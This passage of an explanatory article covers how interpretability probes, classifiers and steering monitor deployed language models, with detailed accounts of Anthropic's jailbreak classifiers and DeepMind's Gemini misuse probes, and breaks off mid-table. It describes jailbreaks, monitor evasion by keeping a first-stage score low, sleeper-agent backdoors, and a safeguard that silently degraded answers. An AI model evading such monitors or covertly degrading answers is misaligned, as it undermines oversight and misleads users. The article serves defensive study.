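# Can interpretability-based monitoring support real-time intervention in deployed AI models?

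## How a running model can be read and interrupted

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer these models to the public run safeguards alongside them, because some users ask for help with weapons or cyberattacks and because the models sometimes invent facts or flatter users. Many of these safeguards are text monitors, which are separate classifiers or language models that read only the prompt, the reply or the model's written reasoning. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. As a model runs, it computes long lists of numbers that users don't see, and some patterns in these numbers correlate with harmful intent, falsehood or deception. Interpretability-based monitoring reads these numbers while the model is running, and the operator can act on the results if they arrive early enough.

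### From prompt to reply

The model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list. Each computes a correction and adds it. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe what one layer does to the list h like this:

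h′ = h + Attention(h)

new h = h′ + MLP(h′)

An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. The residual stream is the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to.

In the prompt "The kettle is", the token "is" enters the first layer as nearly the same list of numbers it would be in any other sentence. In some layer, attention adds information about kettles from the earlier token, and later layers add corrections that favour words such as "hot" or "boiling". After the last layer, the model converts the finished sum into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Attention at each position covers only that token and earlier ones, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) calls it the natural place for any computation that depends on the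 full input, and detectors often read activations there for the same reason. The model in that paper has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, so reading the residual stream once per layer for a 1,000-token prompt produces about 130 million numbers.

*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) describes two phases in how a model responds to a prompt. During prefill, the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the reply. During decoding, it produces one token at a time, using each new token as input for the next, until a special token marks the end. The software running the model can stop generation between any two tokens.

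### Reading an activation, and changing one

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a chosen property. They collect examples with known labels, such as harmful and harmless requests, record the activations, and fit the classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

score = sigmoid(w·x + b)

Here x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. The probe fires when the score passes a threshold. One can also picture w as a direction in the space of possible activations, with w·x measuring how far the activation extends in that direction.

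Suppose activations had only three numbers, and training had produced w = (1.5, −1, 0.5) and b = −2, with the threshold at 0.9. For a token with activation (2, 1, −2), w·x is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Adding b gives −1, and the sigmoid of −1 is 0.27, so the probe doesn't flag the token. For a later token with activation (3, 0, 1), w·x is 5, the sum is 3, and the score is 0.95, so the probe flags it.

Real probes do the same with thousands of numbers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's jailbreak detectors, which start from this formula and apply it at each token, sometimes joining activations from several layers into one long x. Very long prompts need more sophisticated ways of combining the scores of many tokens, and Google DeepMind has built some for its Gemini models. All these probes are attractive because they add little computation. *Building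 Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model has already computed x to produce its output, so only the probe itself is extra, whereas a second language model of similar ability could double the computation.

A probe requires someone to name the property in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, then uses them to approximate the original. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the use of many entries at once. Each entry, or sparse feature, has its own direction, and its strength on a given token can serve as a detector score. Researchers name the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one most, but these names are guesses. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature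 Superposition in Neural Networks*, recount an older experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators found a pattern in 82% of the top-scoring text sets for random directions, about as often as for the model's own coordinates. The rebuilt activation is also imperfect, so an SAE always leaves out some of the original.

Steering changes the activation while the model is generating. The operator usually picks a direction v and a strength α, and replaces the activation x with x + αv at some layer, which changes the input to every later layer. A common way to compute v is to average the activations on examples of wanted behaviour and subtract the average on examples of unwanted behaviour. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with a medical chatbot that gives up sound advice as soon as the patient objects. The operator takes the average for examples of keeping to an honest assessment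 under pressure, subtracts the average for examples of giving in, and adds the difference at each decoding step. Operators need to choose α carefully because, in a benchmark that Shi and colleagues review, a larger α steadily reduced how well the model followed instructions for every steering method tested.

### What an operator can do with a flag

| Response | What happens to the reply | What a false alarm costs |
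|---|---|---|
| Log it | Generation goes on, and the record waits for later review | Storage and a reviewer's time |
| Escalate | A slower, stronger classifier checks the exchange | Computing, perhaps a short delay |
| Refuse | The user gets a refusal instead of an answer | An innocent user gets nothing |
| Stop mid-reply | Generation ends, and text already on screen stays there | A truncated answer |
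| Steer | Generation goes on from altered activations | A possibly worse answer, with no visible sign of why |
| Call a person | The reply or action waits for a human decision | Minutes of delay and some human patience |

Operators can combine these interventions. In a hypothetical case from Barez and colleagues, a monitor detects features for explosives feeding into features for a particular chemical. It pauses generation, records what it detected and flags the case for human review, and it can replace the halted text with a stock refusal. Escalation is the usual first step when traffic is heavy. In a cascade, a detector that uses little compute checks everything and passes doubtful cases to one that uses more. Kramár and colleagues give their probe two thresholds: requests below the lower one go through, those above the upper one are treated as attacks, and those in between go to a language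 model. Human review works poorly as the second stage if flags are frequent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users of its coding tool who had to approve each command and eventually stopped paying close attention to what they approved.

Steering is the only intervention in the table that changes the model's computation to try to produce a different reply. Refusing, stopping and escalating are gates, which control whether a reply goes ahead or is cut off partway, without changing how the model produces it. A gate therefore needs only a trustworthy detector, while steering also needs a place in the computation where a change has the desired effect.

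### What counts as real time

A verdict is in time if it arrives before the harm, and that moment depends on the use.

The earliest useful time to run a probe is during prefill, before the model generates its first token. The probe reads the activations at the last position of the prompt, and if it flags the request, the system can block the answer before the user sees any of it. However, this check is based only on the request, which may seem harmless until the model starts to respond.

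A detector can score a reply between tokens as the model generates it, and stop it at any point. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) notes that when users read a reply as it streams, a classifier that waits for the complete text may flag harmful content only after it is visible, while withholding the reply until the check is over loses the speed benefit of streaming. Checking continuously avoids both problems, but the detector must then judge unfinished text, which is often ambiguous. Anthropic tested how often the stop comes too late with the text classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Its researchers took replies that the output classifier had blocked, cut each one at the token where the score first crossed the threshold, and examined what a user would have seen. The block came too late in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

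When a model acts as an agent, running commands or editing files, a monitor can sometimes intervene after the reply is complete, because a proposed command does nothing until something executes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already has a check at this point. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an automated reviewer that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, leaving the agent to look for another route. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes documentation according to which the reviewer is a separate model that reads the conversation, so it is a text monitor. A probe could run at the same point, where it would have more time than during generation, because a half-second delay is much less disruptive before a command than before every token.

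*Undercurrent*, an open-source library for live probing (Khatri, 2026), offers two modes. In the first, generation waits for an inline probe to finish, and the probe can abort the request. In the second, an asynchronous probe processes a queue of activations alongside the model without delaying it, but in this library it can only observe and report. Any work an inline probe does makes the user wait longer, and how much longer depends on the serving engine, the software that runs the model for many users at once.

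### How often the detector is wrong

A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Raising the detector's threshold can lower the false positive rate, but risks raising the false negative rate.

Suppose a detector scores two harmful exchanges 0.95 and 0.40, and three harmless ones 0.60, 0.27 and 0.10. With a threshold of 0.9, it raises no false alarms but misses one of the two harmful exchanges. With a threshold of 0.3, it catches both but also flags one of the three harmless ones. AUROC measures the ranking without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful exchange scores higher than a random harmless one. The harmful exchange scores higher in five of the six possible pairs here, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

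A detector with a high AUROC can still be unusable, because harm is rare. If 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% raises about 1,000 false alarms. Even if it misses nothing, about ten of every eleven flags are wrong. Whether that is acceptable may depend on how the operator responds to a flag. Refusing every flagged exchange would block about 1,000 harmless ones, while escalating them would only add about 1,100 checks.

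### A signal need not be a cause

A detector can be right every time and still measure something that plays no part in producing the behaviour. In the three-number example, the second token, (3, 0, 1), scored 0.95. Steering against the probe by subtracting w once gives (1.5, 1, 0.5). The score drops to 0.38 and the probe stops firing, because the change was along the direction it measures. But suppose the later layers produce the bad behaviour using a different direction, u = (0, 1, 2). Then u·x is 2 both before and after the change, so the model still produces the behaviour even though the probe no longer detects it.

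The reason is that w and u are at right angles. A probe can learn such a w whenever the two patterns tend to occur together in its training examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, makes the general point in terms of correlation. A successful probe is evidence about the information in an activation, but it doesn't establish whether the model uses that information in its own predictions. Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature on a six-level scale. A working probe supports only the lowest two levels, and showing that the model uses the feature requires intervening and observing a change in behaviour.

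*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google. The researchers told the model to answer deceptively whether factual statements were true, took a probe for truth, and used an SAE to break the probe's direction into features. Some features strongly influenced both the probe and the model's answer, while others mattered only to the probe. Removing 16 of the shared features flipped 13% of the answers, against 6% for an equal number of probe-only features and 1% for random ones. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's own reading the most. The flips did not reliably make the model more honest. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, regardless of the facts, so a feature can help cause an answer without offering a precise way to control it.

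The opposite mismatch also occurs. In image models trained to count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found places where a change flipped the answer even though probes could read almost nothing there. But detection and control sometimes align. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measured the angle between the best detecting direction and the best controlling direction. The angle was near 0° for the format of a reply but about 83° for invented facts, which means that a push along one direction moves the activation only about an eighth as far along the other.

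None of this counts against a gate, which can stop a reply when a probe detects bad behaviour, without identifying the cause. Barez and colleagues cite probes that detected the triggered behaviour of "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a hidden cue, with an AUROC above 0.99. The probes' training examples contained neither the cue nor the bad behaviour. Repairing a reply does require knowing the cause, and finding a suitable place to intervene takes separate experiments. When a detector fires in a running model, is there still time to prevent the harm, and is stopping the reply enough, or must the system also find and change the cause?

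## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, which screen every exchange with a probe

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), guarded its model Claude with two separate language models and used no interpretability. One model checked the prompt, and the other checked the reply token by token as it streamed. Anthropic meant them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting strategies that extract detailed answers to most of the dangerous questions in a field such as chemical weapons. To make the training data, its researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a language model generate examples of both. The constitution permitted explaining high-school chemistry, for instance, but not how to purify restricted chemicals.

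An early version of the classifiers refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a public product. A later version, built from the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts. Without classifiers, the Claude model they protected refused only 14%. The later version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

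The early version also went through red-teaming, in which testers try to break a system. One tester appeared to have defeated it completely, but the classifier had flagged the exchange. A bug in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag. Real-time intervention therefore requires software that cuts the stream when the detector fires, as well as timely detection.

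### Reusing what the model has already computed

A separate classifier has to process text that Claude has already processed. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this duplicated work Anthropic could avoid. They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The detectors classified only the prompt, since prompts account for most of the tokens a deployed model processes.

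They tried two approaches. One was to retrain a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier, sharing all the earlier layers with the original. The other was a linear probe, in three variants. A mean probe averages the activations over the whole prompt and scores the average, which works badly on long prompts because a short harmful passage hardly changes it. A suffix probe appends a question about whether the text is harmful and reads the activation at the end of that question. An exponential-moving-average (EMA) probe scores every token and keeps a running average:

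e_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·e_(t−1)

Here s_t is the probe's score at token t, e_t is the running average, which starts at 0, and α is 0.5. Each new score counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. The prompt's final score is the highest value the average reaches. If the average is 0.1 and the next token scores 0.9, the average rises to 0.5. Two more tokens scoring 0.9 raise it to 0.7 and then 0.8, so a run of high scores counts for more than an isolated high score, wherever it occurs in the prompt.

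| Detector | Extra computation, as % of the guarded model's | Detection performance |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier, extra small | 0.6 | Better than the mean probe |
| Separate classifier, small | 2 | Slightly below the EMA probe |
| Separate classifier, medium | 9 | Above the EMA probe |
| Separate classifier, large | 25 | About level with the retrained layer |
| Mean probe | 0.1* | Below every separate classifier |
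| EMA probe | 0.1* | Between the small and medium classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3 | Similar to the EMA probe |
| One retrained layer | 4.25* | About level with the large classifier |

The figures with asterisks are illustrative, because the true costs depend on model details that Anthropic keeps confidential. The other figures are approximate. The performance measure is a version of AUROC that focuses on false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, since ordinary AUROC gives too little weight to the low rates that a production system needs.

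Retraining more than one layer brought no clear improvement, which suggests that most of the information a classifier needs is already in the activations near the end of the model.

Cheap detectors were also useful as the first stage of a cascade. If the first stage passes on a fraction f of harmless prompts, the average cost per prompt is:

total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

Suppose the second stage uses as much computation as the guarded model, and the first stage passes 4% of prompts to it. Together, the two stages then use 4.1% of the guarded model's computation with the EMA probe (0.1% + 4%) and 8.25% with the retrained layer. In the experiments, cascades that began with either of these used less than a tenth of the strongest classifier's computation, with little loss in performance. Some did slightly better than the strongest classifier alone, probably because the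 two stages made different mistakes and the first removed some of the second's false alarms.

A serious gap in the study is that its attack data came from people who were attacking other Claude models and didn't know about these detectors. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes might do worse against someone who targets them directly, partly because they sit inside the model under attack. A cascade adds another risk, because an attacker who can keep the first stage's score low never reaches the second stage.

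### One classifier for both sides, then two stages

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) describes the next system. The original classifiers judged prompts and replies separately, so they could miss harmful replies that look harmless without the prompt. Anthropic replaced both with a single exchange classifier, which scores the prompt first, then uses it as context to score the reply in small batches of tokens as the model generates them.

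Red-teamers tried to obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one attack obtained answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, less than half the rate. The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair.

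A two-stage cascade reduced the compute required. A small language model screened every exchange and passed about 10% to a classifier roughly three times its size. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from the newer model behind the second stage. Testers found high-risk vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as with the exchange classifier. No attack in the bounty programme drew answers to all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

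The first stage used most of the remaining compute. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the small one uses about 0.33. The small one runs on every exchange, while the large one runs on a tenth of them and so adds only 0.1 on average. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total. Making the second stage more efficient would save little, so the obvious next step was to replace the small model with a probe.

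### Training a probe on labels for whole exchanges

A probe that monitors a reply as it streams needs to produce a score at every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same 200 harmless tokens and only one later turns harmful, that one is labelled 1 and the other 0. Ordinary training compares the score at each token with the label of the whole exchange, so the score that minimises the error on the shared opening is 0.5. The probe would learn to give a harmless opening a fairly high score because harm sometimes follows it.

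*Constitutional Classifiers++* makes two changes to training. The first is to smooth the scores over a sliding window. Let z_t = w·x_t + b be the probe's raw score at token t, before the sigmoid (this is called a logit). The smoothed score is the average over the latest M tokens:

m_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

The researchers used a window of M = 16 tokens, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. If one token in the window has a logit of 12 and the other fifteen have −4, the average is (12 − 60)/16 = −3. The sigmoid of −3 is about 0.05, so the spike has almost no effect. Sixteen consecutive tokens with moderately high logits would raise the average above zero. Smoothing removes isolated false alarms, but it doesn't solve the problem of the shared opening.

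The second change deals with that by giving each position a weight in the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

a_t = exp(m_t/τ) / Σ_j exp(m_j/τ)

loss = Σ_t a_t · BCE(y, sigmoid(m_t))

The sums run over all positions with a full window. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is the standard penalty for a yes-or-no prediction. If p is the predicted probability of harm, BCE is −log p when the exchange is harmful (y = 1) and −log(1 − p) when it is harmless (y = 0). The weights a_t sum to 1, and because they depend on the exponential of the smoothed score, the highest-scoring positions receive nearly all the weight. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how the weight is spread, from all on the top position when τ is very small to equal across positions when it is very large.

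For example, a harmful exchange might have three positions with smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 4. BCE is about 4.02 at each of the first two positions and 0.02 at the third. An equal average would give a loss of about 2.7, and training would push up the scores of the harmless opening. The weighted loss is only about 0.02, because the third position, which the probe already scores as harmful, gets more than 99.9% of the weight.

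If the exchange is harmless and the scores are the same, the third position is a false alarm with a penalty of 4.02. An equal average would reduce this to about 1.35, but the weighted loss stays at about 4.02. The weighted loss therefore lets the probe give a harmless opening a low score without penalty, but heavily penalizes a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange. This suits a streaming gate, where a single flag is enough to end the reply.

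In live use, the system replaces the sliding window with an exponential moving average, so it needs to store only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. They set the thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks, doing better than the extra-small separate classifier and nearly as well as the one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did worse without the smoothing, without the weighting, or when it read only some of the model's layers. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier, so it was not a straightforward replacement.

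Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which means they tended to miss different attacks.

### The production system

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange during generation. If its score stays below the threshold, nothing else happens. If the score passes the threshold, an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 checks the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

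final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe still contributes to the score at the second stage, but the classifier can outweigh it. For example, a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −4 give a combined logit of −0.7, which the sigmoid converts to 0.33. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would let that exchange through, even though the probe alone gave it 0.88.

The probe acts as a gate, so it only has to detect harmful text, not find its cause, and software outside the model decides whether generation may continue. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists feeding the classifiers' signals into the generation process as an idea for future work, so it too treats detection and control as separate steps.

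| System | Computation (original pair = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The headline reduction in computation, about 40-fold, compares the last system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. The reduction is about 29-fold against the original pair and about eightfold against the two-stage cascade. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. A count of arithmetic operations doesn't include the work of getting activations out of the serving software without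 delaying other users.

The last column shows that the probe-based system flagged more traffic than either of the two earlier systems, so the probe's main benefit was that it used less compute.

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions with at least half of an unguarded model's detail. This is a good result, but one vulnerability is too few to estimate a precise rate. At the original system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with roughly a one-in-nine chance of one or none. The evidence that the final system is safer than the exchange classifier is weaker still, because that classifier's rate would have produced fewer than two on average. Anthropic had also changed four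 of the eight questions and the bounty rules between campaigns.

The red-teaming partly fills the gap in the earlier study, because the testers attacked a system that contained the probe. Cunningham and colleagues had worried that probes might be easier to defeat, but Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are harder for an attacker to manipulate than its output. An attack that kept the probe's score low would have avoided the second stage, and few attacks succeeded, which is indirect evidence that keeping the score low is difficult. The published results don't include a test of the probe alone against attackers who target it.

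### 3,800 refusals against 500 flags

Anthropic compares the new system's rate of 0.05% with the first system's 0.38%, a drop of 87%. However, the new rate counts flagged exchanges, while the earlier one counts refusals.

The 0.38% is the increase in refusal rate when Anthropic added classifiers to the model, measured on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. That is a difference of about 19 conversations, and those classifiers covered only chemical weapons. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment, in which the new system scored real traffic without affecting users. It is the share of all Claude Sonnet 4.5 exchanges that the system flagged from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, and the system covered a wider range of weapons. Anthropic calls this a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports it for production traffic as a whole. The rate therefore includes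 any correct flags, and the number of harmless exchanges among the 500 is unknown.

A closer comparison is with Anthropic's newer implementation of the original design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, or 730 refusals per million. The probe-based system had about a third fewer, at 500 per million. This comparison is still inexact because the two systems guarded different models at different times.

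The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of those exchanges. If the system had refused everything the probe escalated, it would have refused more than 100 times as many exchanges as it did with the second stage.

### The classifiers in live use

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both now use probe-first cascades, with DeepMind's protecting Gemini, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a monthly review of research. Anthropic has said less about how its newest safeguards work internally. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train competing models on Claude's output. The launch post, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, describes them as "separate AI systems" that prevent the main model from responding. That description fits a cascade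 like the one above, but doesn't establish whether the first stage is a probe.

When a Fable classifier fires in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, now answers instead and the user gets a notice. A false alarm therefore lowers the quality of the answer somewhat rather than blocking it. Natural20's *Mythos 5 just got released* explains that developers who connect their own software to Fable receive a blocked response unless they build this fallback themselves.

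The same newsletter gives Anthropic's estimate that fallback occurs in under 5% of Fable sessions, or fewer than 50,000 per million. A session can contain many exchanges, though, and the new classifiers cover far more subjects than weapons. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", which makes the classifiers fire on many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through.

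Keeping the classifiers separate from the model made them easier to adjust. On June 12, after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the US government placed export controls on the model and Anthropic suspended it. Within about two weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It restored access on July 1. Anthropic later loosened its biology screening. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes starting with a very broad classifier and later rewriting its constitution to permit harmless uses in detail. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this reduced biology blocks by about 85%.

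According to the system card that Willison (2026) quotes, one of Fable's original safeguards reduced Claude's effectiveness on requests about building frontier language models and did not inform the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. The revised *System Card* (2026) describes a fallback to an Opus model instead. People had objected that they had no way to know they were getting worse answers. Any operator who steers a model in secret would face the same objection.

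Anthropic has since added a check that runs after the reply. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes appending a short instruction to each conversation so that Claude writes a brief safety assessment of it. This takes little extra compute because the model's earlier computations on the conversation are still in memory. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed. The assessment comes too late to stop the reply, and blocking every flagged conversation would wrongly affect about 10,000 of every million harmless ones. But it can rank conversations for human review and help Anthropic improve the classifiers that act in time.

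## Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini check prompts for requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues did their research on one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that now run in Gemini products. These probes read only the prompt, so a gate can act during prefill, before the reply begins. The prompt is complete, unlike the partial replies that Anthropic's probe evaluates, but it can run to a million tokens and contain only one harmful sentence.

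### Attackers and defenders ask similar questions

Defenders and attackers both need to find weaknesses in software, so their questions can look alike. In the researchers' data, a question about how hackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach counts as harmless, while a question about how to carry out an SQL injection, which slips an attacker's commands into a database query, counts as an attack. A student on a security course might ask either one. Both also resemble requests for ordinary coding help, which are far more common, so a slightly oversensitive detector will block many innocent programmers.

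Google has seen attackers exploit this by posing as security researchers or as students in hacking competitions. A probe can't detect whether someone is lying about their job. Google can avoid this problem for some users by vetting them in advance. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reports that Google is releasing that newer model first to a select group of trusted defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google still needs a classifier to screen everyone else's requests.

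The researchers trained their probes on about 3,200 examples, almost all of them short. Security experts selected and labelled the short attacks. Each probe read activations from a single layer, halfway through the model.

### Why probes trained on short prompts miss long attacks

The main finding is that a probe can work well on short prompts and fail almost completely on long ones. A linear probe that averages its scores over the prompt missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. The researchers made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories to a request. They put the harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

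The reason is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a probe gives a score of 8 to each token in a 10-token harmful passage and −2 to every other token, and the system flags a prompt if its combined score is above 0. The table compares three ways of combining the scores. The last column is a harmless prompt in which one token happens to score 6.

| Combined score | Harmful passage in 20 tokens | Harmful passage in 10,000 tokens | Harmless 10,000 tokens, one stray 6 |
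|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 3 | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Best 10-token window | 8 | 8 | −1.2 |

Averaging detects the passage in the short prompt. In the long one, 9,990 harmless tokens outweigh it, and the mean differs from that of a harmless prompt by only 0.01. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, because the mean is likely to vary by more than that between ordinary prompts.

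The maximum detects the passage in a prompt of any length, but it also flags the harmless prompt because of one stray token. False alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, a 1,000-token prompt has a 1% chance of a false alarm. For 10,000 tokens the chance is about 10%, and for 900,000 tokens a false alarm is almost certain.

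Using the highest average score over any 10-token window classifies all three prompts correctly. The harmful passage fills a window and keeps its score of 8, while the stray token's window includes nine tokens at −2, which lower the average. But the window has to be about as long as the passages it is meant to find, because a window containing a harmful phrase of only two tokens would average exactly 0, and the phrase would go unflagged.

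Training on long prompts also works, but it takes a lot of memory. If a model's activations at one layer have 4,096 numbers per token, a million-token prompt produces about 4 billion numbers at that layer, or 8 gigabytes at two bytes each. The researchers couldn't fit a full set of long examples in their processors' memory and had to keep moving data in and out, which made training 22 times as expensive. They therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

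### Attention, MultiMax and rolling-means probes

The new probes differ mainly in how they combine information from many tokens. First, a small MLP with two layers of width 100 converts each activation x_j into a shorter list:

y_j = MLP(x_j)

An attention probe then computes two numbers for each token. The value v·y_j is the token's score, and q·y_j determines how much weight that score gets. The lists v and q are learned in training. The result is a weighted average over the n tokens of the prompt:

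attention score = Σ_j exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j)

A probe usually has several such pairs of v and q, called heads, and adds up their results. This design was already in use, and it improves on a plain mean because the probe can learn to give most of the weight to suspicious tokens.

The probe can still miss an attack in a long prompt, because many harmless tokens can together outweigh a few harmful ones. Suppose harmful tokens score 8 and harmless ones −2, as before, and q·y_j is 5 for harmful tokens and 0 for the rest. Each harmful token then has about 148 times the weight of a harmless one. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, ten harmful tokens get 60% of the total weight, and the score is 4. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same ten get only 13%, so the score falls to −0.7 and the probe misses the attack.

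When trained on short prompts, the attention probe missed 88% of long attacks. Kramár and colleagues attribute its trouble with long prompts to firing too often, but it raised no false alarms on the long harmless prompts, so dilution fits the results much better.

The MultiMax probe replaces the weighted average with a maximum. With H heads, its score is:

MultiMax score = Σ_h max_j (v_h·y_j)

Each head of a MultiMax probe uses its highest-scoring token from anywhere in the prompt, so harmless text can't dilute the score, but a stray token in a harmless prompt can raise it. This was a serious problem in the experiments. A MultiMax probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and a version with 20 heads flagged 82% of them.

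The third design, which the researchers call the Max of Rolling Means Attention Probe, applies attention inside a sliding window. For a window of w tokens ending at position t, one head computes:

r_t = Σ_j exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ_j exp(q·y_j), for j from t − w + 1 to t

rolling-means score = max_t r_t

The default is w = 10, with ten heads. Each token shares attention weight only with the others in its window, so a harmful passage gets the same score in a short prompt as in a long one. A stray high-scoring token can still raise its window's score if it gets a large enough weight. If the stray 6 from the table had 148 times the weight of each of its neighbours, its window would score about 5.5 instead of −1.2.

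None of these probes needs to keep the whole prompt in memory. An attention probe can update its average as each token arrives:

new average = old average + β × (new value − old average)

Here β is the new token's share of the total weight so far. Each head stores only the average and the total weight. A rolling-means probe also stores the scores in its current window and the highest result so far. The extra computation therefore grows linearly with the length of the text, and the same update would work during generation.

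The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search through about 2,500 probe designs. AlphaEvolve has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. The search started from an attention probe and arrived on its own at taking a maximum over tokens. The best design performed about as well as the rolling-means probe. The scores that guided the search were calculated partly on long prompts, so this result is weaker evidence that short examples are enough.

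### Error rates on nine kinds of prompt

The researchers tested every detector on nine datasets that differed from the training data. The comparison included Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor, instructed to classify the prompt. The first four rows show false positive rates, and the next five show the share of attacks missed.

| Test data | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | MultiMax probe | Rolling-means probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
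|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
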